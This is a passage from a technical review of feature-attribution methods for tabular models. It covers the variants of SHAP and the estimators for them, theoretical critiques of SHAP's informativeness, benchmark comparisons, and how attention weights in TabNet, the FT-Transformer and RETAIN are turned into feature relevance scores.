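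Under marginal SHAP, x₁ adds 2 in both orders and x₂ adds 0, so the values are (2, 0). Under conditional SHAP, x₁ adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, while x₂ adds 1.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives (1.2, 0.8). The model doesn't use x₂, yet x₂ gets 40% of the credit. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because knowing x₂ changes v even though x₂ never changes f.

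### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. That function is hard to estimate, so they assumed the features were independent and approximated it with the marginal value function. The two functions agree when the features are independent, but features in real tables rarely are. Researchers then disagreed about whether to correct the approximation or the definition.

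Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, aim to correct the approximation. They argue that v(S) should be the best estimate of the model's prediction given only the values of the features in S, and the conditional average is the estimate with the smallest squared error. Another objection to the marginal version is that it creates impossible rows, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the current job. The training data contained no such people, so the model's outputs for them may be meaningless.

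Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP's definition was wrong to use conditional expectations. They distinguish between a person's real features and the numbers that enter the program. We can change one input to a program without changing the others, even if the real features influence each other. The other inputs then keep their usual distribution, and averaging over it gives the marginal value function. They wrote the paper partly to discourage attempts to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates, and they name the work of Aas and colleagues as an example.

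*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, defends both versions for different purposes. It calls marginal values true to the model because they credit only the features the model uses, and conditional values true to the data because they spread credit over features that carry the same information.

They support marginal values with a logistic regression trained on peer-to-peer loans. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them one at a time with the average, and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much further when they used the marginal ranking. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is exactly the change that this replacement produces, so the result was guaranteed and the experiment illustrates their argument more than it tests it.

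To make their case for conditional values, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 true genes than marginal SHAP did, because it also credited genes the lasso had dropped. However, marginal SHAP did about as well when applied to an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to train, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. Researchers who want to learn about the data can therefore often change the model instead of the explanation.

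Conditional SHAP values may also help find proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. A lender could check in the same way whether a model depends indirectly on a characteristic the lender excluded, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also reveal this.

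There is a stronger argument for using the marginal version to explain a refusal, because in the worked example an applicant who typed in a different x₂ would get the same score. The choice is less clear if the applicant changes x₂ in real life and x₁ changes as a result. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines v(S) by such real-world interventions. If x₂ causes x₁, the causal values are (1.2, 0.8), the same as the conditional ones. If x₁ causes x₂, or some third factor causes both, they are (2, 0). Using this method requires knowing which of these is true, and it is seldom possible to tell from a table of past applicants.

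### KernelSHAP

A set of M features has 2^M subsets, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a billion for thirty. Lundberg and Lee designed KernelSHAP to estimate SHAP values for any model from a sample of these subsets, which they call coalitions.

For each sampled coalition, the software makes copies of the row, keeps the coalition's features, and fills in the others from background rows. It runs the model on the copies and averages the outputs to get v(S). With 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, one explanation takes 200,000 model runs.

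The software then fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are in S. It chooses the φ values that minimise

Σ w(S) × (v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ)², with w(S) = (M − 1) / (C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|))

The inner sum covers the features in S, and C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, so the regression must match both exactly, which guarantees efficiency. For ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition. If it uses only a sample of coalitions, it returns estimates that vary between runs.

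LIME's developers, by contrast, chose its regression weights by judgement. LIME also uses a different reference point. According to Aas and colleagues, SHAP explains how a driver's predicted crash risk differs from the average for all drivers, while LIME explains how it differs from the average for similar drivers.

KernelSHAP normally uses the marginal value function. Aas and colleagues kept its regression but changed how it fills in the unknown features. One version assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, and another gives more weight to training rows that resemble the known part of the row. In a simulation with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all their versions were more accurate than the original when the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. However, they measured accuracy against the true conditional values, so the original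 was less accurate partly because it estimates marginal ones.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for decision trees without sampling coalitions. Lundberg, Erion and Lee first define v(S) by tracing a row through the tree to one or more leaves. At a split on a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that fits the row. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. v(S) is the weighted average of the values at those leaves.

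Repeating this for every coalition would take far too long. The algorithm instead goes through the tree once, tracking what proportion of the coalitions of each size would reach each branch. It needs the sizes because the Shapley weights depend on them. By additivity, the model's values are the sums of the values for its trees. The running time is proportional to TLD² instead of TL2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, D the depth and M the number of features. A model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features takes 0.08 seconds. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimates that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to explain its kidney-disease dataset with low noise, and more than three years for the interaction values.

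This rule for v(S) is a fifth value function, called path-dependent, and its attributions can differ between trees that make identical predictions. Suppose an alarm outputs 1 for patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. In the training data, 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% have only a cough. For a patient with both, marginal and conditional SHAP each give the two symptoms 0.3. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives fever 0.45 and cough 0.15 if the tree splits on fever first, and the reverse if it splits on cough first. The split is uneven because, in the fever-first tree, v for fever alone is 0.8, the conditional value, while v for cough alone is 0.5, the marginal value.

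*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that the path-dependent rule generally estimates neither the marginal nor the conditional version, however large the dataset. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example of two equivalent trees in which the same feature has SHAP values of opposite sign.

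TreeSHAP also has an interventional mode, which computes marginal values from a background dataset. The results are exact for those background rows, but the running time grows with the number of rows, and a small sample may represent the population poorly. For CatBoost, whose trees use the same split at every node on a level, Filom and colleagues derived a formula that uses the whole training set and allows the results to be stored in lookup tables.

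The SHAP library's documentation lists the path-dependent and interventional modes and an automatic setting. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent mode by default. Two analysts can therefore both report "TreeSHAP values" for the same model and patient but have different numbers, so a report should state the mode and, if it is interventional, the background data.

### Conditional values from tabular foundation models

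Neither mode of TreeSHAP gives true conditional values, which have always been slow to estimate. One approach estimates each v(S) by training a regression on the features in S, with the model's outputs as the labels. This works because the conditional average is the best prediction, in squared error, of the model's output from those features. But every coalition needs its own regression, and 14 features form 16,384 coalitions.

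Tabular foundation models make conditional Shapley values more practical to compute because they need no retraining for each coalition of features. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) gave TabPFN the relevant columns for each coalition and read off its predictions. Their method can explain any kind of model. They used TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5, which are older than the current one.

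The researchers first simulated eight normally distributed features, for which they could calculate the true values. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assumed a normal distribution did even better, but got notably worse when the researchers changed the distribution.

The true values are unknown for the five real datasets, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared gap between the full prediction and the estimated v(S), where lower is better. TabPFN scored best on three of the five. Two of these were versions of a table of abalone measurements, whose numerical features have an average correlation of 0.89. On the version with only numerical features, TabPFN scored about 1.1, compared with 8.7 for a method that treats the features as independent. On the other version, it improved on the previous best method by about 3% and took four minutes instead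 of twelve hours, although it ran on a graphics processor and the older method did not.

The results were weaker for models built from trees, whose outputs change in jumps. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse there, but on a wine-quality table its error was between 0.129 and 0.145, while regressions based on random forests reached 0.071. Treating the features as independent gave 0.145, so some versions of TabPFN were barely better than that. The approach is also still slow. On a census table with 14 features, its fastest setting took almost 11 hours to explain predictions for 162 people.

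## What a SHAP value reveals about the model

Unlike an EBM's contributions, SHAP values are not part of the model's own calculation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that any explanation of this kind that is simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that always agreed with a black box would be the black box, so nobody would need the original model, which would have been interpretable from the start. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user does not know which.

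Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about which features the model uses. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may depend only on those. Rudin prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

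### An exact sum

Rudin's argument works best for explanations that are models, such as LIME's linear approximation, because one can run them on many rows and count how often they disagree with the original model. SHAP values are only a list of numbers for one row. By the efficiency axiom, TreeSHAP's values plus the baseline always add up to the model's output, so they would score 100% on a test of agreement for every patient, even though nobody could use them in place of the model.

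Agreement with the output is therefore a weak test. A method that assigned the whole difference to the first feature in the table would also pass. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, mention a more extreme case, an "explanation" that just repeats the prediction, which is perfectly faithful but gives the user no new information.

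An exact sum also leaves open what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose a small tree predicts the risk of readmission from creatinine alone:

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Share of patients | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 60% | 10% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 20% | 40% |
| Above 2.5 | 20% | 20% |

The average risk is 18%. For a patient with a creatinine level of 2.4, the model predicts a risk of 40%, so creatinine gets a SHAP value of +22 percentage points. This value correctly compares the patient with the average patient, but it does not describe the model's behaviour near 2.4. If the level rose to 2.6, the predicted risk would fall to 20%, perhaps because the sickest patients in the training data got more treatment, like the asthma patients in the pneumonia data. A doctor who saw only the SHAP value would naturally but wrongly conclude that a higher level would raise the predicted risk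 further.

### Guessing the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the efficiency axiom under another name, with the average prediction over the background data as the reference.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

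Marginal SHAP has both properties. Conditional SHAP lacks linearity when features are correlated, so the theorem does not apply to it in the same way. The previous section showed an example of this, in which conditional SHAP gave credit to the unused feature x₂.

The creatinine tree illustrates the idea of the proof. With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output minus the average output. If the predicted risk below 1.5 is raised from 10% to 60% and the rest of the table stays the same, the average risk becomes 48%. The SHAP value for the patient at 2.4 then falls from +22 to −8, even though the predictions for patients with similar levels haven't changed. Adjusting the model far from the patient can produce any attribution without changing the model's behaviour nearby. It can also give two models the same attribution when they behave in opposite ways near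 the patient.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on guessing. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours, for example whether the output rises or falls as income increases. Specificity is the user's worst success rate over all the models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the worst success rate over all the models with the other. For any decision rule based on the attribution,

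specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so in this worst-case sense the attribution is no better than a coin.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value and that some of the background data lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the person with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not. Decision trees do not strictly satisfy it either, because their outputs change in steps, but the creatinine example shows that their SHAP values can mislead in the same way.

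Like positive and negative Shapley values, those near zero can be misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. That inference does not follow, because a feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when the model responds strongly to it.

The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a much simpler attribution, the gradient (the slope of the model's output at the person's own values), always reveals whether the model responds to a small enough change in a feature. SHAP can fail to reveal even this, because its values depend on distant rows.

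A worst-case theorem might matter little for ordinary models, so the analysis also covers average performance. It starts with models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the background data, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 in between 25% and 50% of these models.

They then trained small neural networks on five public tables, including one of credit applications. For each numerical feature of a test row, they made 20 copies with the feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on them. This showed whether raising or lowering the feature actually increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Answers to these two questions based on KernelSHAP or integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Integrated gradients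 averages the slope along a straight line from a reference row to the actual row and multiplies it by the difference between the two. LIME and plain gradients did much better than chance on some tables and failed on others, and there was no way to know in advance which tables they would fail on.

The procedure that supplied the true answers can also be used in place of SHAP values. To find out whether an extra $5,000 of income would change a loan decision, a lender can change the income and run the model again. Broader questions take more runs. For a model with ten features whose output doesn't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. That is a tenth of the 200,000 runs in the previous section's KernelSHAP example. The number of runs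 needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Suppose an auditor knows only that a lender's model belongs to some family F, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits, and what it predicts for one applicant. The model could then be any member of F that makes the same prediction. The explanation narrows these candidates to the ones that also have the same explanation for this applicant.

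A smaller group is not necessarily a more useful one, because it may still contain models with every kind of behaviour. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the groups by their Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of flexibility:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random rows, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The formula measures how well the best member of F can match these random labels. An explanation counts as informative if it narrows the group to one with strictly lower complexity.

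By this definition, marginal SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for rows that share at least one feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, a random new row almost certainly shares none. A deep enough tree can give each new row its own tiny leaf with any output and still have the averages that produce the same SHAP values. The explanation therefore does not constrain the model's predictions for other people.

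For trees with a fixed maximum depth, SHAP values are informative if n is large enough. A tree with K levels has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Once it has used them all to fit the sampled rows, its average output can only fall within a limited range, and the SHAP values may require an average outside that range. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose limits on a model's complexity, and similar facts about it, to make explanations more useful. Boosted trees fall between the two results because each tree is usually shallow but there may be thousands of them.

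The pessimism about SHAP comes partly from the definition of "informative". Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. Yet in an additive model, everyone with the same income has the same SHAP value for income, so the value does reveal something about the model. This doesn't count here because the proof assumes continuous data, where no two people have the same income. The proof does not directly cover data with repeated values, such as ages in whole years or incomes rounded to the nearest thousand. The definition is also yes-or-no, so an explanation could count as informative while ruling out very little. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measuring how much an explanation reveals to future work.

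### A relevant feature with a score of zero

A third line of criticism uses small models whose behaviour anyone can check by hand. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give this example with two yes-or-no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row to explain is the last one, which has an output of 1. As long as x₁ stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂, so only a change in x₁ can alter it. One would expect an explanation to attribute the output entirely to x₁.

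The four rows are equally common, so the features are independent, and marginal and conditional SHAP give the same result. The average output is 0.75 if neither feature is known, 1 if only x₁ is known, 1.25 if only x₂ is known, and 1 if both are.

| Feature | Change if it comes first | Change if it comes second | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1.25 − 0.75 = +0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.25 |

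SHAP assigns all of the attribution to the feature that makes no difference to the output and none to the feature that determines it. These values are exact, so better sampling would not change them.

Marques-Silva and colleagues define relevance logically. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values in the row guarantee the prediction. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break that guarantee. Here the only minimal set is {x₁}, so x₂ is irrelevant.

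The mismatch arises because the averages include rows where x₁ is 0, whose outputs a designer can choose freely. Changing those outputs to −2 and 2 doubles the SHAP value of x₂ to 0.5 and leaves that of x₁ at zero. The effect also depends on how common such rows are. If only 10% of rows had x₁ = 0, the original outputs would give x₂ a SHAP value of 0.05, and x₁ would still get zero.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, extend these examples from models with a handful of possible outputs to models with continuous inputs and outputs, including one whose output never changes abruptly. In one of these, the relevant feature again gets a SHAP value of 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.5. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The examples are hand-built,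 so they prove that the problem can occur but don't show how often it does in models trained on real data.

### Averages and interactions

One possible reply is that, by definition, a SHAP value measures how the average output changes as features become known, not whether a feature guarantees the prediction. The values in the example are correct by that definition. Learning that x₂ is 1 does raise the average output from 0.75 to 1.25. On this view, the mistake is to read a SHAP value of zero as meaning that the feature does not matter for this prediction. But that reading is common, so the reply defends the formula more than the way people use it.

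Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, provide a way to see where the zero comes from. They show that each value function splits a model into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and interactions among pairs and larger groups. The SHAP value of feature i for a given row is then

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

A feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In the example, x₁ has a main effect of 0.25, x₂ has one of 0.5, and their interaction is −0.5. Each feature gets half the interaction, so the SHAP values are 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for x₁ and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for x₂. The value for x₁ is zero because its main effect and its share of the interaction cancel. SHAP interaction values would list these two effects separately and so show that x₁ is active. They would still not satisfy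 Marques-Silva and colleagues, because x₂ would keep its main effect of 0.5.

A purely additive model has no interactions, so only the main effect fᵢ remains. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal SHAP then returns the model's own terms, each shifted to average zero, even if the features are strongly correlated. Conditional SHAP does so only if the features are independent. To check this, Bordt and von Luxburg trained an EBM without pair terms on American census data and ran KernelSHAP on it. The SHAP values for one feature lay almost exactly on the EBM's curve. For models with pair terms, SHAP interaction values recover the terms in the same way, up to a choice of how to divide effects between pairs and single features, which purification also requires.

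This result removes half of the logical objection. If a feature has no effect on an additive model's score, its curve is flat and its SHAP value is zero for everyone. But a feature that affects the score can also have a SHAP value of zero. In the readmission model from the first section, creatinine's SHAP value is zero for a patient whose creatinine is exactly average, even though any change in creatinine would change the score.

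The result also does not solve the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues describe. The creatinine tree is an additive model with one term, and an EBM with the same table would also list +22 for the patient at 2.4. But the EBM also provides the rest of the table, so a doctor can see that the risk drops above 2.5. A SHAP value is a single point on the curve that the table describes. An analyst can recover more of the curve by plotting many patients' SHAP values against their creatinine levels. If the model contains interactions, the points scatter, because patients with the same creatinine level get different SHAP values depending on their other features.

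Bordt and von Luxburg also define a series of explanations between these extremes. The simplest is the list of SHAP values, and each later one allows interactions among larger groups of features. The last reproduces the model's output as a sum of up to 2ᴹ terms for M features, or 1,024 terms for ten. This makes Rudin's argument precise, because a complete explanation is the whole model in different notation, and for a complicated model it is far too long to read. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest predicting income needed very high-order interactions, so the list of SHAP values leaves out a lot for that model.

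### Changing the value function

Marques-Silva and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function, which they blame for the problem. In their version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, v is 1 for {x₁} and for both features together, and 0 for {x₂} and the empty set. The Shapley values are then 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as one would hope. They prove that irrelevant features always get zero under this rule.

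Unlike SHAP values, the new scores are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered a patient's risk, and they are not in units of risk. For a numerical prediction, someone also has to decide how large a change counts as a different output. Guarantees are hard to verify for complex models, so the researchers' software, nuSHAP, only checks whether a guarantee holds among a sample of rows. A row outside the sample may break it.

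Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP on several public datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top ranks. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on a simple dataset of iris flowers, but between 0.05 and 0.43 for boosted trees on three larger tables. The low scores better support the conclusion that the two methods measure different things than Létoffé and colleagues' case against SHAP. The overlap was also low, at 0.31 to 0.37, for a logistic regression on census data, even though logistic regression is an additive model, the kind whose terms SHAP can recover exactly.

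### A test with known answers

Comparing attribution methods with each other cannot show which one is right. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, instead generated tables from known formulas, so that the correct attributions could be calculated.

Each of the three tasks had 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, each class had a score that was a weighted sum of five features, and the winning class was the one with the highest score after adding random noise. The nonlinear task used sines, squares and products of five features. The interaction task used six features, mostly in products, such as x₀x₁ + x₂. The other features in each task were noise. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and defined a feature's true attribution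 as the slope of the winning class's score formula multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, ignoring the sign.

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method. It starts from the network's slope at the row, keeps only the directions in which the network responds strongly across the training data, and multiplies the result by each feature's distance from the average. The first number in each table cell is the average rank correlation with the true attributions, and the second is the share of credit that went to noise features.

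| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 / 7% | 0.52 / 24% | 0.53 / 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 / 16% | 0.51 / 41% | 0.47 / 50% |
| LIME | 0.70 / 17% | 0.36 / 62% | 0.23 / 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 25% | 0.40 / 45% | 0.43 / 53% |

LIME did well where a linear approximation suits the data and poorly elsewhere. SHAP did better, but on the interaction task it assigned half of its attribution to features unrelated to the outcome. The new method scored best on both measures in all three tasks and was at least 300 times faster than SHAP.

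However, the "truth" in this experiment favours some methods, because it comes from slopes, which are closer to what AGOP-IxG computes than to SHAP's averages. It also describes the data-generating formula rather than the network. The networks fitted their training data perfectly but classified only 84% to 92% of new rows correctly, so they had probably memorised some noise. If a network uses a noise feature, an attribution that credits the feature is faithful to the network but counts as an error under Katakam's measure.

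Katakam also tested the methods on two real tables, census data on income and a dataset of credit card defaults, where nobody knows the true attributions. The test averages each method's attributions into one global ranking, replaces the top features with their average values, retrains the network and measures how far its accuracy falls. A better ranking should cause a steeper fall. The methods barely differed. Averaged over removals of up to half the features, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst was about 1.3 percentage points on the income data, where AGOP-IxG came last, and 1.8 on the credit data.

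This test separates the methods poorly for several reasons. Averaging over thousands of people hides errors in individual explanations, which the synthetic test examined. Retraining also lets the network replace a removed feature with a correlated one. On the income data, accuracy rose slightly, from 81.5% to about 82%, after the first removals for every method except LIME. On the credit data, the network had little accuracy to lose. It was right for 77.4% of customers, and about 78% of the customers in that dataset did not default, so a model that always predicted repayment would have done as well.

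Both tests used one type of neural network and an approximate version of SHAP designed for such networks, so they do not show how accurately TreeSHAP would recover known attributions from boosted trees.

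## How attention becomes a feature relevance score

Attention weights, unlike SHAP values, come from the network's own calculation. But turning them into one score per feature takes further steps, and developers have chosen different steps for different models.

### A weighted average

Attention starts with a vector for each feature. The network multiplies every vector by three learned matrices, which gives the feature a query, a key and a value. To update one vector, it compares that vector's query with all the keys. Each comparison produces a score, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

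Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Suppose a readmission model gives these weights to three features, and each value is a single number instead of a vector:

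| Feature | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Creatinine | 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.40 |
| Earlier admissions | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The output is −0.23. Age has by far the largest weight but the smallest contribution. Creatinine has the largest effect on the output and lowers it, but its weight of 0.2 shows neither the size nor the direction of that effect. In a real network the values are long vectors, so one feature can raise some numbers in the output and lower others, and the effect on the prediction depends on the later layers.

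Even the contributions in the last column are incomplete. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) point out in *XAI for Transformers* that the output depends on the inputs both directly, through the average, and indirectly, through the weights. Suppose the network uses a diabetes flag only to form the query. The flag determines whether the weight goes to age or to creatinine, so changing it could change the prediction completely. But its contribution is zero for every patient because it adds nothing to the average. Features that act as switches in this way are a problem for most of the methods below.

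### TabNet's masks

TabNet uses sparsemax instead of softmax because sparsemax can produce weights of exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights add up to one. Scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0, whereas softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

The mask at step i is

M[i] = sparsemax(P[i−1] · h(a[i−1]))

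Here a[i−1] is information from the previous step, and h is a small trained layer that turns it into one score per feature. P, called the prior, discourages reuse of features. It starts at 1 for every feature, and after each step the network multiplies it by γ − M[i], where γ is a setting. If γ is 1 and a feature gets the whole weight at one step, its scores at all later steps are multiplied by zero. If γ is 1.5 and a feature gets a weight of 0.8, its prior falls to 0.7, while that of an unused feature rises to 1.5. Developers can also add a training penalty for masks that spread weight over many features. The number of features TabNet appears to use therefore depends partly on settings chosen before training.

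To get one score per feature, Arık and Pfister weight each step's mask, M[i], by the size of that step's output. Each step produces a vector d[i]. The network replaces the negative numbers in it with zero and adds the result to a running total, from which a final linear layer computes the prediction. The step's weight, η[i], is the sum of the positive numbers in d[i]. A feature's aggregate importance is the sum of η[i] × M[i] over the steps, rescaled so that the scores of all features add up to one.

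The invented example below has two steps, and the second has the larger output:

| | Creatinine | Age | Earlier admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask at step 1 (η = 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mask at step 2 (η = 4) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Importance with step weights | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Importance if the masks are simply added | 40% | 25% | 35% |

Some applied papers simply add the masks. Kweon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Epithelial Cytokine Responses*, trained TabNet to predict from microscope images whether lab-grown airway tissue would show an inflammatory response. They ranked 49 image features by adding the masks over all steps and samples. In the example above, that method moves creatinine from last place to first.

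The step weights are also only approximate, because the final linear layer can multiply a large step output by a small or negative number, which η does not reflect. The aggregate importance also has no sign.

A zero in the mask keeps a feature's value out of that step, but the feature can still affect the choice of mask, so Arık and Pfister's statement that it should make no contribution to the decision is only partly true. The mask at step 2 depends on a[1], which step 1 computed from the features it used. If step 1 uses the diabetes flag, the flag can have a zero in the second mask and still determine whether step 2 uses creatinine or age.

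The aggregate importance can miss such a switch. If every number in d[1] is negative, η[1] is zero, and the features used at step 1 gain no importance from that step. But a[1] still passes to step 2, so the flag can have an importance of zero and still control the prediction. Such switches are realistic. In one of Arık and Pfister's synthetic datasets, feature 11 determines whether the outcome depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6.

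A feature with a zero in every mask may also affect the prediction. The first mask depends on a[0], which Arık and Pfister's equations do not define. If the software computes a[0] from the whole row before any masking, every feature can influence the first mask and, through it, the later ones. Kweon and colleagues describe each mask as a function of the whole input vector, which is consistent with a[0] being computed this way.

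### The FT-Transformer's average

The FT-Transformer, introduced by Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, has no masks. It appends an extra vector, the summary token, to the feature vectors, passes them all through the same attention layers, and computes the prediction from the summary token's final state. The attention weights used to update the summary token are therefore a natural place to look for feature relevance.

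Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. The relevance of feature j is the average

pⱼ = (1 / nHL) Σ pⱼ(row, head, layer)

over n rows, H heads and L layers, where each term is the summary token's weight on feature j. For a local explanation, one can average over the heads and layers for a single row.

Gorishniy and colleagues call averaged attention a heuristic and recommend it mainly because it takes little compute. It needs one run of the network per row, while a permutation test, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much the predictions worsen, needs one run per feature plus one more. They found that averaged attention matched the permutation ranking about as well as integrated gradients did, but note that attention and integrated gradients do not necessarily agree with each other.

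The average gives every head and layer equal importance, which can be misleading. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports experiments that disabled heads that mix features in TabPFN-2.5, a tabular foundation model. On each of its two synthetic datasets, one head had a much larger effect than the others, and the layer with the largest effect differed between the datasets.

Different layers can also attend to different parts of the table. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) maps the attention weights in a TabPFN model on a table with two informative features and many random ones. In layer 3, most of the weight was on the outcome label. In the middle layers it spread across the features and then began to concentrate, and by layer 12 it was on the two informative features. Averaging over all the layers would understate that final concentration.

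### RETAIN's signed contributions

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed RETAIN, a network for medical records that avoids several of these problems. Its input is a patient's sequence of visits, each a row of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. They trained it to predict heart failure, using an American health system's records of patients with and without the diagnosis.

The model first turns each visit into a vector by adding up one learned vector per code. Two recurrent networks then process the visits one at a time, from latest to earliest. The first gives each visit a weight α, and these weights add up to one. The second gives each visit a vector β, with entries between −1 and 1, that rescales the visit's vector entry by entry. The model adds up the weighted, rescaled visit vectors and applies a linear output layer W.

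Once the weights are known, every remaining step is linear, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per code. For code k in visit j, the contribution is

ω = αⱼ × W(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) × xⱼₖ

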